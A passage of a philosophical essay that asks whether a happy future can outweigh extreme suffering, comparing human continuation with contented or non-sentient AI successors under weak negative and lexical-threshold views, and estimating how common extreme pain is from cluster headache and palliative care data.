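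MacAskill and Moorhouse think this is perhaps the least implausible way to put a limit on value. They also show that, on one version, a civilisation spread across the reachable universe could lose half its potential value by using one part in 10²² of its resources for bad things. A ceiling on value also implies that no amount of good could compensate for some amounts of suffering, which brings the view close to a lexical-threshold view.

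### Does suffering deserve extra weight?

People ordinarily give suffering some extra weight in their moral judgments. In a study of 474 Americans, Caviola and colleagues asked one group to imagine a world of people who were either as happy as someone falling in love or as unhappy as someone being tortured. On average, this group thought about 75% had to be happy for it to be better that the world existed, which is three happy people for each unhappy one. This could just mean that torture feels worse than falling in love feels good, so a further study of 356 people used a scale from −100 to +100 on which the best and worst feelings were equally far from zero. Participants still wanted 72% to be happy when the feelings were extreme and 65% when they were mild, or about 2.6 and 1.8 happy people per unhappy one.

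These ratios are well below the break-even points in the running example, but they are hard to interpret as weights. Other participants compared mildly happy people, near +1 on the scale, with people at −100, and asked for 82% to be happy, or about 4.5 happy people for each suffering person. Taken literally, that would give happiness more than twenty times the weight of suffering. People seem to have thought more about how many were happy than about the total amount of happiness. In a much smaller pilot study that Caviola and colleagues describe, psychologists asked 14 people how much pleasure for one person would justify giving someone else a minute of intense pain. The lowest answer was 800 minutes, but the question was about causing pain, not about which world is better.

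Ord objects that giving suffering extra weight makes no sense until we know what units the weight applies to. If a unit of happiness and a unit of suffering are defined as equal when they matter equally morally, there is no room for extra weight. If they are defined as equal when they affect a person's wellbeing equally, the units already reflect how good or bad a trade is for that person, and extra weight counts against some trades that benefit everyone. For example, if everyone in a group wants to accept 5 units of suffering in exchange for 10 of happiness, each of them would gain, but a weak view with a weight above 2 implies that the trade makes things worse.

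The same problem arises for Continuation. Suppose 100 people share its happiness and suffering equally, so that each has 10 units of happiness and 1.3 of suffering. If these are units of wellbeing, each life is clearly good for the person living it. At a weight of 10, however, each life counts as −3, so the world would be better with machines that feel nothing. Unlike Ord's trade, the non-sentient future isn't worse for anyone, because these people never exist in it. But someone who holds a weak view still has to explain why a life that is good for the person living it makes the world worse.

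Knutsson is right that equal weighting needs common units just as much, but that doesn't answer this question. A better reply is to choose units that do not already reflect what is good for people. Center for Reducing Suffering's *Point-by-point critique of Ord’s “Why I’m Not a Negative Utilitarian”* proposes felt intensity. A pain could still matter more than an equally intense pleasure. Knutsson mentions just noticeable differences, the smallest changes in feeling that a person can detect. Benthamite suggests building the happiest possible brain and the most miserable one from the same number of particles, and counting each as one unit. If we could measure them, any of these units would give the extra weight a clear meaning. None of them shows what the weight should be, and it is hard to see why particles should matter morally.

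Knutsson adds that suffering may be worse for the person than equally intense happiness is good. Accepting five units of intense suffering in exchange for ten of intense happiness might then be bad for everyone, and a weak view would be right to reject the trade. The first study by Caviola and colleagues offers some support. A second group of participants considered the mix of happy and unhappy time within each person's life, rather than the mix of happy and unhappy people, and also asked for about 75% happiness.

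This reply is persuasive, but it gives up much of what separates weak views from classical utilitarianism, which weighs everyone's wellbeing equally. If the extra weight on suffering only reflects how bad it is for the sufferer, we could measure everything in wellbeing and drop the weight without changing the ranking. A future in which every life is good for the person living it could then never rank below an empty one.

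It also creates a problem for Contestabile's calculation. He interprets the asymmetry in these studies as a fact about how people experience suffering, not as a moral judgment. But someone who puts her life on step 3 has presumably already taken into account how bad her suffering feels, so multiplying her score by a further factor may count this twice.

A weak negative view could instead count happiness and suffering equally within each life and give extra weight only to lives with negative totals. In a review of Ord's essay, Contestabile quotes this version from Gustafsson's *Against negative utilitarianism* (2022). He rejects views that override people's own trade-offs but defends giving priority to those whose lives are bad overall. Weighting whole lives avoids condemning a trade that everyone wants, and it makes non-sentient successors harder to favour. Suppose that 90 people in Continuation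 have lives worth +10 and another 10 have lives worth −3. The unweighted total is still 870, as in the running example, but Non-sentient succession is now better only if the weight exceeds 30 (900/30), instead of 7.7. The Gallup ratios are also more relevant to this version, since they compare whole lives.

### When the weight is very high

Knutsson notes that weak negative views include some that care almost only about reducing suffering. Dividing the formula by *w*, which doesn't change the order of the futures, shows why:

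*H*/*w* − *S*.

As the weight on suffering grows, happiness matters relatively less, and the ranking depends almost entirely on which future has less suffering. At a weight of 1,000, Continuation scores −129,000. Doubling its happiness would raise the score only to −128,000, the same gain as removing a single unit of suffering.

A strict negative view, on which only suffering counts, ranks the two successions equally because neither contains any. With a weight of 1,000 on suffering, the contented successors still come out ahead, 400 to 0, but just half a unit of suffering in total would lower their score to −100 and put the non-sentient successors ahead. In practice, someone with a weight this high would have much the same worries as a strict negative utilitarian, and would favour contented successors only if almost certain that they would hardly ever suffer.

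The two views still differ when there is an enormous amount of happiness. Contestabile's review describes another case from Gustafsson, a choice between giving everyone a century of bliss followed by a pinprick and having one person suffer a century of torture while everyone else feels neither pleasure nor pain. If there are enough people, the pinpricks add up to more suffering than the torture, and a strict negative utilitarian must choose the torture. Suppose a century of bliss is worth 10,000 units and a pinprick is a thousandth of a unit of suffering. Even if suffering is weighted 1,000 times as heavily as happiness, each blissful life is worth 9,999, so a weak view favours bliss for everyone. At that weight, enough happiness would also outweigh Continuation's 130 units of suffering, but it would take more than 130,000 units.

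## Can a happy future outweigh extreme suffering on a lexical-threshold view?

On a lexical-threshold view, no amount of happiness could outweigh Continuation's 130 units of suffering, because 30 of those units are extreme, whereas enough happiness could outweigh them all on any weak view with a fixed weight.

On a lexical-threshold view, the future with less extreme suffering is better. If two futures contain equal amounts of extreme suffering, the better one is the one with more happiness after subtracting its milder suffering.

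| | Extreme suffering (*E*) | Happiness minus milder suffering (*V*) | Rank |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Contented succession | 0 | 400 | 1 |
| Non-sentient succession | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Continuation | 30 | 900 | 3 |

Continuation would still rank last if its happiness were multiplied by a billion, but it would rank first without its 30 units of extreme suffering, because its *V* of 900 would then determine its rank. The ranking therefore depends heavily on how many people, if any, suffer this badly.

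Tranquilism, with Gloor's extension, ranks the two successions equally because pleasure adds nothing to a moment without craving. On a lexical-threshold view, they tie only on extreme suffering, and the contented successors' 400 units of happiness break the tie. These successors would still rank above machines that feel nothing if they also had 399 units of milder suffering, such as boredom, toothache and disappointment. They would rank below the machines only if they had more than 400 units of milder suffering or any extreme suffering, whereas under tranquilism a single minor discomfort would be enough.

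### Moments and whole lives

*Clarifying lexical thresholds* (Vinding, 2020) describes one view on which suffering crosses the threshold when it is so intense that the sufferer cannot consent to it in the moment. The same pain might be bearable for an hour and unbearable after a day, so the threshold depends on the person's overall state of mind rather than on a fixed intensity of pain.

Mogensen's threshold applies to whole lives rather than to single experiences, so an hour of agony need not put an otherwise good life below it. But if a man is miserable every day for sixty years, his life could fall below the threshold even if he is never in agony.

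Whether the threshold applies to moments or to whole lives can reverse the ranking. Suppose that many future people share the 30 units of extreme suffering, so that each has a few terrible hours in a life that is good overall. Continuation still comes last if the threshold applies to moments. If it applies to lives, nobody falls below it, so all the suffering goes into the ordinary sum and Continuation comes first, with 1,000 − 130 = 870. The example therefore assumes at least one life below the threshold.

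Mogensen's definition also doesn't imply every ranking in the table. It ranks Non-sentient succession above Continuation, because Non-sentient succession adds nobody with a level of wellbeing to the people alive now, while Continuation adds happy people and at least one tortured life. But it doesn't determine whether adding contented successors is better than adding nobody. Someone who thinks that new happy lives are neutral could accept the definition and rank the two successions equally. Ranking the contented successors first requires the further claim that happy lives improve the world when no tortured life comes with them.

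### Mogensen's argument

Some philosophers find the lexical-threshold view plausible in itself, and support it with stories like Ursula K. Le Guin's "The Ones Who Walk Away from Omelas". In the story, a city's happiness depends on keeping one child in misery in a locked room. Many readers sympathise with the few citizens who leave when they learn of it. Mogensen thinks these readers are reacting to a wrong done to the child, since leaving does nothing to help her. He then imagines her in a distant country, where the city's happiness no longer depends on her misery but rescuing her would still destroy that happiness. In this version, he does not find the city's happiness too little to justify letting her suffering continue.

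The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Comments on Mogensen's "The weight of suffering"* objects that the child's suffering is far from the worst there is, and that destroying a city may be bad for other reasons. It suggests starting with a world where nobody exists and asking whether to create the happy people and the sufferer together. This case is closer to the present comparison, since a peaceful handover destroys nothing. But people who disagree about lexical thresholds will probably disagree about this case too, so an argument from more general premises would be useful.

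Mogensen offers one with five premises:

1. Completeness: given any two populations, either one is better or they are equally good.
2. Transitivity: if *X* is at least as good as *Y*, and *Y* is at least as good as *Z*, then *X* is at least as good as *Z*.
3. Separability: adding the same people to both sides of a comparison never changes the result.
4. Some number of tortured lives is worse than any number of lives that are almost, but not quite, worth living.
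5. However many good lives we add to the world, adding enough bad lives with them makes things worse overall, even if each bad life is only slightly bad.

The fourth premise is that the Reverse Repugnant Conclusion is false. In Tim Mulgan's version, a vast population whose lives are almost worth living would be worse than ten billion people living long lives of unrelieved agony. Many people find this conclusion very hard to believe.

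The first stage of the proof shows that if ten billion tortured lives are worse than any number of almost-worthwhile lives, then so is one tortured life. Suppose instead that one tortured life were no worse than a million almost-worthwhile lives. By separability, two tortured lives would be no worse than one tortured life plus a million almost-worthwhile ones, which would be no worse than two million almost-worthwhile ones. Repeating this step, ten billion tortured lives would be no worse than 10¹⁶ almost-worthwhile ones, which contradicts the fourth premise.

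The second stage brings in happiness. By the fifth premise, for any happy population, there is some number of almost-worthwhile lives such that adding both to the world would make it worse. By the first stage, one tortured life is worse than all of those lives together. So adding the happy population and one tortured life would also make the world worse, however large and happy the population is.

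### The cost of rejecting a premise

Mogensen does not endorse this conclusion. He thinks its most serious drawback is that it appears to make extinction desirable, which in the running example means ranking Non-sentient succession above Continuation. He therefore considers the drawbacks of rejecting each premise.

Mogensen cannot take seriously the idea of giving up transitivity. Without separability, the value of creating people could depend on how others fare in places and times we cannot affect. He quotes Derek Parfit's remark that "research in Egyptology cannot be relevant to our decision whether to have children".

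Completeness is easier to doubt, since two populations might be neither equally good nor one better than the other. But the proof uses completeness only in its first stage. Without it, there is still some number of tortured lives that no happiness can outweigh, though that number may be greater than one. Even ten billion would be few compared with the 10²⁸ expected future people in an estimate Mogensen cites. With that many people, the expected number of tortured lives would stay below ten billion only if each person's chance of having one were less than one in a billion billion.

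One could reject the fourth premise by accepting the Reverse Repugnant Conclusion, as total utilitarians do. Mogensen mentions three philosophers who cannot see what is repugnant about it. One could also deny that either population is worse than the other. But if adding a bad life always makes things worse, this means giving up completeness as well. It would still follow that the immediate end of all sentient life would be no worse than a future with enough tortured lives.

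Rejecting the fifth premise means holding that some lives are good enough to justify creating any number of slightly bad ones. Mogensen describes a theory that gives each life one score for what is deep and important, such as autonomy or meaning, and another for more trivial goods and bads. In the simplest form of the theory, the second score matters only when the first is tied. A life that is almost worth living scores zero on the first, so no number of these lives can cancel out one deeply good life. *Totalism Without Repugnance*, by Nebel, develops a related but different theory that is also called the lexical-threshold view.

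Southan, summarizing Mogensen's paper, explains that rejecting the fifth premise leaves open the possibility that very good lives outweigh tortured ones. This may be the best option for someone who wants to rank Continuation first. A human future full of meaningful lives could then be better than one of merely comfortable AI successors, even if the human future included some torture. The successors' future could rival it only if their lives had depth as well as comfort.

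One could also accept the conclusion and deny that it is so hard to accept. Mogensen himself observes that the threshold could be so low that we may doubt anyone will ever live a life that bad. The Center for Reducing Suffering asks whether extinction would be bad at all if everyone freely stopped having children, and suggests that evolution may have biased us towards continued existence. If so, we have reason to trust our horror of an empty world less. But evolution probably also shaped our horror of agony, so the explanation doesn't clearly favour either side.

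### A chain of slightly milder pains

The most common objection to lexical views moves from terrible suffering to mild discomfort in small steps. Vinding's example starts with burning at 500°C for a day, then at 490°C for ten days, then at 480°C for a hundred days, and so on down to 50°C for 10⁴⁵ days. If each item is worse than the one before, because it is only slightly milder and lasts ten times as long, then by transitivity the last is worse than the first. But on a lexical view, no amount of mild discomfort can be worse than a day of extreme suffering. So it seems there must be a step where a difference of ten degrees matters more than any length of time.

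Vinding replies that temperatures are not experiences. Someone kept at 50°C for long enough would be in agony, so the chain does not end in mild discomfort. This is a fair criticism of the example, but the objection still holds, because we can replace the long burns with brief, separate experiences in different people, each slightly milder than the last.

Vinding (2020), in *Lexical views without abrupt breaks*, gives a stronger reply using a theorem by the philosophers Gustaf Arrhenius and Wlodek Rabinowicz. Suppose that three seconds of torment are worse than any number of stubbed toes, but that enough stubbed toes can outweigh one second of torment. Enough one-second episodes can outweigh a two-second episode, and enough two-second episodes can outweigh a three-second one. There is then no break between one step and the next, even though no number of stubbed toes can outweigh the three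 seconds.

The theorem is correct, but using it to defend the view requires rejecting separability, as the first stage of Mogensen's proof shows. Suppose one second of torment is no worse than a million stubbed toes. Separability then lets us replace three seconds of torment one at a time, so three seconds are no worse than three million stubbed toes. To avoid this conclusion, the defender must say that how bad a second of torment is, relative to stubbed toes, depends on how many other such seconds there are. If three strangers suffer one second each, this is the kind of dependence that Parfit found absurd. The defender also can't combine this reply with Mogensen's argument, because that argument assumes separability.

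The dependence is more plausible within one person, who may find the third second of torment harder to bear because of the first two. Vinding allows for this. But the objector can then build a chain of whole lives, each containing slightly less torment than the last. Thornley argues in *A Dilemma for Lexical and Archimedean Views in Population Axiology* that lexical views about good lives must either treat some life as better than any number of slightly worse ones, or leave the ranking of populations radically incomplete. The same reasoning applies to bad lives.

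A defender might accept a sharp break. Vinding (2022), in *Lexicality between mild discomfort and unbearable suffering*, points out that hedonists already accept one, since they think no number of neutral moments is as bad as one slightly unpleasant moment. Perhaps unbearable suffering has a kind of badness that mild discomfort lacks, for instance because a different brain circuit produces it. The first trace of this badness would then also be a step from nothing to something. The comparison makes sharp breaks less mysterious, but it doesn't explain why a billion headaches could never outweigh a trace of the other kind of badness, since each headache, unlike a neutral moment, contributes something bad.

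Vinding prefers to say that claims about lexical priority can be true to a degree, an idea that Knutsson has developed. In a chain of a hundred steps, each state might be lexically worse than the next to degree 0.01, and the first lexically worse than the last to degree 1. This removes the sharp break, but it makes intermediate cases hard to judge. If the worst suffering in one future is lexically worse than the worst in another to degree 0.4, we need a further rule to decide whether more happiness can make up for it.

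Vinding also argues that rejecting lexical views has counterintuitive results of its own, because enough mild discomfort would then be worse than a full day of intense suffering. This is a serious problem, and it gives us a reason to tolerate some arbitrariness about where the threshold lies.

Alexander argues in *Against Lexical Suffering Focused Utilitarianism* that lexical-threshold views fail wherever the threshold is set. If the threshold is a level of intensity, a billion people suffering just below it is a better outcome than one person suffering just above it, and adding more billions does not change the ranking. A future in which all the successors suffer just below the threshold would therefore rank above a happy human future with a single case of extreme suffering.

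Alexander also considers a threshold for the total amount of suffering, which many smaller pains could cross together. Past suffering may already have crossed it, and from then on any further pain outweighs any joy. Whether ice cream is worth a poke with a paper clip could then depend on whether someone broke a leg 10,000 years ago. In the running example, Contented succession would still come first, since it contains no suffering. Continuation would come last even without its 30 units of extreme suffering, because its other 100 units of suffering would also take priority over happiness.

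Aaron Bergman's defence of a lexical view prompted Alexander's essay. In a comment on the essay, Bergman denies that there is suffering only slightly below the threshold, and thinks that what Alexander calls barely non-extreme suffering would feel extremely different from extreme suffering. On this view, one could keep making extreme suffering milder without ever making it non-extreme, just as subtracting 1/3, then 1/9, then 1/27 and so on from 1 never gets down to 0.2. The arithmetic is right, but only because the steps keep shrinking. If suffering can become milder in small steps of equal size, a finite number of them will cross any finite gap. Bergman would need evidence that suffering is not like this, and presents the analogy only as an aid to intuition.

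### When tiny probabilities decide

So far we have treated the amounts of suffering as certain. Suppose there is a one-in-a-trillion chance that a contented successor will someday suffer extremely, while non-sentient successors certainly feel nothing. If avoiding any chance of extreme suffering matters more than any amount of happiness, non-sentient succession ranks higher, even if the contented successors had a trillion times as much happiness. Happiness could decide only between futures with exactly the same risk of extreme suffering, and two futures will almost never have exactly the same risk.

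Nobody can be certain that a complex AI system feels nothing. If there is a one-in-a-billion chance that the supposedly non-sentient successors will suffer just as badly, Contented succession returns to first place. The order of the two successions then depends on which of these tiny probabilities is smaller, and we have no good way to estimate either. Continuation is more clearly last, because extreme suffering among future humans is not a remote possibility. If even a small chance counts, Continuation stays last even when the threshold is set so low that perhaps nobody will ever cross it.

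In *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, Huemer (2010) argues that every way of handling risk causes trouble for lexical views. Giving priority to any chance at all is absurdly demanding. Giving priority only to certainties makes the threshold almost irrelevant, because hardly anything is certain. The remaining option is to give priority only to chances above some cut-off, such as one in a thousand.

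Suppose the contented successors live in a million settlements, each with an independent one-in-a-million chance of a case of extreme suffering. Each settlement's risk is well below the cut-off, so its happiness can justify that risk. But the chance of at least one case across all the settlements is about 63%, which no amount of happiness can justify. Huemer makes the same point about criminal trials. A court might convict only when it is nearly certain of guilt, but over millions of trials it will almost certainly punish someone innocent.

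Smith's *How to Model Lexical Priority* offers defenders some help, though it doesn't argue that anything has lexical priority. If we treat a death as infinitely bad, a medicine with a 20% chance of killing a patient is no worse than one with a tiny chance, since the expected harm of both is infinite. Smith avoids this by scoring outcomes on separate scales, much like *E* and *V* above, and calculating an expected value on each. The safer medicine is then better. But avoiding even a tiny chance of death still takes priority over preventing any number of headaches. Smith therefore also allows us to ignore sufficiently small risks, as most of us ignore the risk of a fatal crash when we drive to a pharmacy to buy painkillers for a friend.

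Ignoring all outcomes below some probability can also leave us with no outcomes to consider. Smith imagines ten million indistinguishable pills, of which one is deadly and the rest relieve headaches. If we may ignore the chance of picking the deadly pill, it seems fine to give a friend a pill at random. But each of the other pills is equally unlikely to be picked, so the same rule would ignore those outcomes too.

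Smith therefore proposes ignoring risks that are sufficiently abnormal, regardless of their probability. Picking the deadly pill would be no more abnormal than picking any other, so we have to take that risk into account. But a fatal crash on a short, careful drive would mean that something had gone wrong, so we can ignore it. Björn Lundgren and H. Orri Stefánsson have raised three objections to this theory. Smith answers them in *In Defence of Normic De Minimis Expected Utility Theory* and outlines ways to modify the theory.

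Smith's proposal could restore the table's ranking of the three futures. Agony is normal among humans, because illness and violence regularly cause it. Among beings designed never to suffer, agony would be a malfunction, so we might ignore it and let their happiness count. This is less convincing if there are millions of settlements over millions of years, because a malfunction somewhere would then be quite normal.

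The Center for Reducing Suffering notes that one can also accept lexical priority in practice without accepting it in theory. For example, someone might give extreme suffering a million times the weight of happiness. A one-in-a-trillion chance of 30 units of extreme suffering would lower the value of the contented successors by only 0.00003 units, so they would still rank first. Continuation, with 30 million units of weighted extreme suffering, would still rank last. Huemer recommends finite weights because they let small risks have small effects. But with a finite weight, enough happiness can outweigh extreme suffering. A little over 30 million units of human happiness would rank Continuation above machines that feel nothing.

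## How common is extreme suffering in human lives?

On a strict lexical-threshold view, a single case of extreme suffering is enough to rank Continuation below a future that is certain to contain none, and further cases don't change that ranking.

The number does matter if the successors might suffer too, because the better future on this view is the one with less extreme suffering, or less in expectation. It also matters if the threshold applies to whole lives, since it is much less obvious that anyone's life as a whole falls below it. Someone who gives extreme suffering a huge but finite weight also needs to know how much of it there is before deciding whether happiness could outweigh it.

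No global statistic tracks extreme suffering directly. The closest measures are counts of seriously ill people who need relief and estimates of the time people spend in the worst pain from particular diseases.

### Serious illness

The broadest count comes from the Lancet Commission on Global Access to Palliative Care and Pain Relief, a group of health researchers. It defined serious health-related suffering as pain or severe distress that comes with a life-threatening or life-limiting condition, or with the end of life, and that only medical help can relieve. According to Kwete, Bhadelia and colleagues in *Global Assessment of Palliative Care Need*, the Commission estimated that 61 million people suffered in this way in 2015. Of these, 25.5 million died that year, 45% of all deaths. Together, the 61 million had at least 6 billion days with symptoms, an average of roughly 100 days each.

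An update by Knaul, Arreola-Ornelas and colleagues (2025), *The evolution of serious health-related suffering from 1990 to 2021*, estimates that 73.5 million people experienced such suffering in 2021, a little under 1% of the world's population. That is 74% more than in 1990, and population growth explains only half of the rise, according to Scimex's *Global demand for palliative care has risen by 74%*.

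To produce such figures, researchers take the number of people who die from or live with each of about twenty groups of conditions and multiply it by the share who suffer seriously. Good data on these shares are scarce, especially outside rich countries, so clinicians often estimate the shares from experience. The Commission also asked 18 palliative care specialists how many days of care a typical patient needs. Only about five of them (27%) replied in the second round.

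The count is a poor guide to extreme suffering because, as Kwete and colleagues acknowledge, it ignores intensity. Its list of symptoms includes dry mouth and mild pain as well as severe pain and delirium. It also includes everyone who needs relief, even a dying woman whose morphine works well. But only 14% of people who need palliative care receive it, according to CU Anschutz's *Palliative care is an overlooked global health priority*.

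The count also leaves out severe chronic psychiatric disorders and the suffering of people living through war or political violence, so it misses much of the suffering of torture victims and people in a suicidal crisis. It covers serious injuries but gives no separate figure for severe burns. The Organisation for the Prevention of Intense Suffering (OPIS) tried to cover every cause with an anonymous survey, described in IAHPC's *Participants Sought for Wide-Ranging Survey on Global Suffering*, which asked how long and how intensely people had suffered. But the survey invited people who had suffered significantly, so it can't show what share of the population has suffered that much.

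### The worst pains

Cluster headache is the best-studied condition that may cause extreme pain. It causes attacks of severe pain behind one eye, usually lasting 15 minutes to three hours. The attacks typically come several times a day for weeks and then stop for months or years, though some patients have hardly any break.

For *Cluster headache is one of the most intensely painful human conditions*, Burish, Pearson and colleagues (2021) surveyed 1,604 cluster headache patients online. The patients rated the pain of their attacks, and of any other very painful conditions they had experienced, from 0 to 10. Cluster headache averaged 9.7, labour 7.2, pancreatitis 7.0 and kidney stones 6.9. Because the same people rated cluster headache and the other conditions, this comparison is more reliable than one between different groups of patients. However, people who answer an online survey about their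 disease may have unusually bad cases.

Parra-Hinojosa (2024), in *Quantifying the global burden of extreme pain*, starts from a 2008 meta-analysis in which 53 of every 100,000 adults had cluster headaches in a given year. That would be about 3 million adults worldwide, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 5.4 million. Based on a simulation of the length, frequency and intensity of attacks, these patients together spend an estimated 5 million days a year in pain at 9 or above, or roughly 40 hours each on average.

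The Lancet Commission's estimate of 6 billion days is more than a thousand times larger. Most of the difference arises because the Commission counts every day with any listed symptom, while the other estimate includes only the hours when one kind of pain is near its worst. The true amount of extreme suffering from illness probably lies somewhere in the very wide range between them.

### What a pain score can miss

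Patients give higher scores from memory than in diaries. In one diary study that Parra-Hinojosa describes, 57 patients recorded 500 cluster headache attacks, with a median score of about 7. Most of them took medicine for most attacks, and they may have left the mild ones untreated, so the study probably understates how bad an untreated attack usually is. In an older study, 42 untreated patients each recorded one typical attack, and 69% scored it 9 or higher. Memory may explain part of the gap between 7 and 9.7, but treatment and the choice of attacks matter too.

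When people judge their lives as a whole, memory may instead lead them to underestimate how bad those lives have been. Vinding's *Essays on Suffering-Focused Ethics* quotes the philosopher David Benatar on studies in which people asked to recall events from their lives listed far more good ones than bad. If so, we might overestimate how often moments cross a threshold and underestimate how often whole lives do.

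The scale also stops at 10, so someone who has already called a kidney stone a 10 cannot report that a cluster headache is worse. In the survey by Burish and colleagues, 72% of cluster headache patients rated their attacks at exactly 10, and some might have chosen a higher number if they could. Psychologists usually address this problem by asking for ratios instead of scores, and the answers suggest that the top scores may cover a very wide range of intensities. Parra-Hinojosa cites a survey of 77 people by Andrés Gómez-Emilsson and Chris Percy, in which half said that the strongest experience of their lives was at least twice as intense as the second strongest.

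The survey is small, and it isn't clear that people can tell when one pain is twice as intense as another. But if the finding is roughly right, two pains that both score 10 could differ greatly in intensity. A lexical threshold might then fall between them, and counting pains by their score on a ten-point scale couldn't show which ones are above it.

Standard health statistics are even less suited to the task. The Global Burden of Disease study gives each condition a disability weight between 0, for full health, and 1, for a loss equivalent to being dead. The weights come from surveys in which members of the public consider short descriptions of health states, according to *Global, regional, and national burden of headache disorders, 1990–2023*. No condition can score as worse than death, though some sufferers describe theirs that way. The weights for terminal cancer with and without pain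 relief differ by only about 0.03, and the Happier Lives Institute has called them implausibly similar.

### What would people trade?

The threshold for extreme suffering depends on what happiness could outweigh, so even a perfect measure of pain would not be enough to locate it. It is hard to establish what sufferers themselves think happiness could outweigh. *Most painful condition known to mankind* describes a Swedish study in which nearly 50% of cluster headache patients reported suicidal thoughts, compared with about 9% of the general population. Parra-Hinojosa quotes a French patient who says that during an attack "you would give everything, including your head, your own life, to make it stop".

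This patient's attacks seem to cross the threshold if it depends on whether someone can consent to the suffering at the time. Yet between attacks, many patients choose to go on living even though they expect more. They may think the rest of their lives makes up for the pain, but they may also fear death or be unwilling to leave their families.

A defender of the lexical view can trust the judgment made during the attack, when the person knows exactly what the pain is like. A critic can instead trust the person's calmer judgment, because someone in agony can hardly think about anything else. A survey could record both judgments, but it could not establish which one to believe.

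Childbirth is a reason not to define the threshold by a pain score alone. Some women who would rate labour at 9 or 10 later choose to have another child. If no good could outweigh pain at that level, they would be making a terrible mistake. More plausibly, the threshold also depends on whether the person can accept the pain, what she thinks it is for, and how long she expects it to last.

Studies of the general public don't settle the matter either. Participants in the study by Caviola and colleagues required, on average, 75% of people to be happy, but this average doesn't show how many of them thought that no percentage below 100 would be enough.

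In a small pilot study reported by Vinding, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger asked students at random moments whether they would relive the experience they had just had. They said no 72% of the time. This is little evidence of how common extreme suffering is, because people can decline to relive a moment that was merely boring.

### One example with three thresholds

We call pain excruciating if it scores at least 9 out of 10, and we compare three thresholds for extreme suffering: any excruciating episode, at least 100 hours of excruciating pain in a year, and a life dominated by agony. The figures below are rough and leave out many causes of suffering, but they show how much the estimated prevalence depends on the threshold.

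The first threshold includes nearly all of the 3 million adults with cluster headaches and many women in labour. If labour pain follows a bell curve with the average and spread that Burish and colleagues report, about 18% of labours reach 9. With about 130 million births a year, that is 24 million women. Burish and colleagues did not ask respondents whether they had an epidural, and the respondents, who have had cluster headaches, may rate labour lower than other women would.

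The cluster headache patients who meet the second threshold are mainly those with the chronic form and no access to treatment. On Parra-Hinojosa's assumptions, there are about 350,000 of them, and they average 596 hours of pain a year. If about 18% of that time is at 9 or above, as it is for patients overall, they average a little over 100 hours a year at that level. If we also guess that one in ten of the 25.5 million people who die each year with serious health-related suffering have this much excruciating pain, that adds about 2.6 million people, who also belong in the first count.

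Hardly any of these people have lives dominated by agony. Even 596 hours is only 7% of a year, although dread and lost sleep can spoil much of the rest. For illustration, suppose one in a thousand of the 73.5 million people with serious health-related suffering meets the third threshold.

| Threshold | People above it in a year |
|---|---:|
| Any excruciating episode | 30 million |
| At least 100 hours of excruciating pain | 3 million |
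| A life dominated by agony | 70,000 |

The first number is about 400 times the last. Other ways of measuring a bad life would give a different result. Vinding notes that around 200 million people placed their lives in the lowest category in a world survey. But someone could choose that category because of poverty or hopelessness without being in agony.

UCLA's *Report Reveals a Significant Global Palliative Care Gap Among Children* attributes 18% of the 10.6 million cases of serious health-related suffering among children in 2023 to premature birth and birth trauma. A baby who dies in pain after two days may have had an almost entirely bad life but suffered far less in total than an adult who was ill for years. Whether such a short life falls below the threshold depends on whether we look at the share of suffering in it or the amount.

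The choice of threshold can change how the futures rank. Suppose Contented succession has a one-in-a-thousand chance of going badly wrong, in which case a billion successors a year would suffer enough to cross all three thresholds. The expected number of cases is then a million a year. If we prefer the future with fewer expected cases, Contented succession ranks above Continuation on the first two thresholds and below it on the third. A future in which the successors certainly feel nothing would still rank above both.

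### Could medicine bring the number to zero?

Existing treatments could prevent much of this suffering. The Lancet Commission estimated that $1 million a year would buy pain medicine for every child under 15 who needs it in low-income countries, according to UCLA, so the cost of the drugs is not the main obstacle. Health workers have to be available to prescribe them, and governments worry about addiction. *Towards opioid access without excess* reports that more than 50 million people in low- and middle-income countries have serious health-related suffering, while an estimated 39.5 million people worldwide have opioid use disorder.

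The need for relief is likely to keep growing as populations age. CU Anschutz cites a projection that 48 million people a year will die with serious health-related suffering by 2060, 87% more than in 2016. This projection measures how many people will need relief, whether or not they get it, so agony could still become rarer if palliative care spread quickly enough. Between 1990 and 2023, the number of children who need relief fell by 36% in high-income countries but rose by 34% in low-income ones.

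Cluster headaches are harder to treat than many other kinds of pain. In a patient survey that Parra-Hinojosa cites, only 14% of people who used triptans, a common type of headache drug, found them completely effective, and 13% said the same of oxygen. Psilocybin, the active ingredient in magic mushrooms, looks more promising. In one study, 22 of 26 users said it had stopped attacks, but the study had no comparison group and its participants had chosen to take the drug, so the true success rate could be much lower. Parra-Hinojosa nevertheless thinks existing treatments could reduce the suffering from cluster headaches by more than 80% within a few years.

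Medicine can't prevent torture. *Most painful condition known to mankind* cites an index of freedom from government torture and political killings, on which 1 is the best score. The score rose from 0.48 in 1948 to 0.67 in 2001 and was the same in 2024. The index does not count victims, but it gives little sign that torture is disappearing. Accidents can also cause extreme suffering, and someone trapped in a fire may suffer terribly before help can arrive. Preventing that would require changing human biology so that pain could warn people of danger without ever becoming unbearable.

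Even a tiny remaining risk would produce many cases over a long future. Suppose that 10 billion people are alive at any time for a million years, and that each has a one-in-a-billion chance of extreme suffering in a given year. There would be about 10 cases a year and 10 million in total. For a 50% chance of no cases, the annual risk per person would have to be about 1 in 14 quadrillion. By the second threshold in the table, the present risk is about 1 in 2,700, so it would have to fall by a factor of roughly five trillion.

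Human beings are therefore very unlikely to reach zero cases and stay there, but someone who compares expected numbers could still rank Continuation above contented successors. If better medicine and safer societies reduced the 3 million cases a year to 3,000, Continuation would involve fewer expected cases than the contented successors whose small risk of disaster amounts to a million a year.

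## Would non-sentient successors reduce suffering in the world or create more?

The running example has so far counted only humans and their successors. But non-sentient successors could also affect how much other beings suffer, for example by closing slaughterhouses, draining marshes or running simulations full of frightened animals. If we count these effects, a non-sentient future could contain much less suffering than Continuation or vastly more, and the earlier rankings may change.

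### Farmed and wild animals

The most predictable effect is the end of animal farming. People slaughtered 87.9 billion land animals in 2024, according to Faunalytics' *Global Animal Slaughter Statistics & Charts* (2026). That was 1.85% more than the year before, while the human population grew by 0.87%. Mood, Lara and colleagues (2023) estimate in *Estimating global numbers of farmed fishes killed for food annually* that people also killed about 124 billion farmed fish in 2019. Their range is 78 to 171 billion because official statistics record fish by weight. Sentience Institute estimates that farms hold about 31 billion land animals and 39 to 216 billion fish at any one time, over 90% of them in factory farms.

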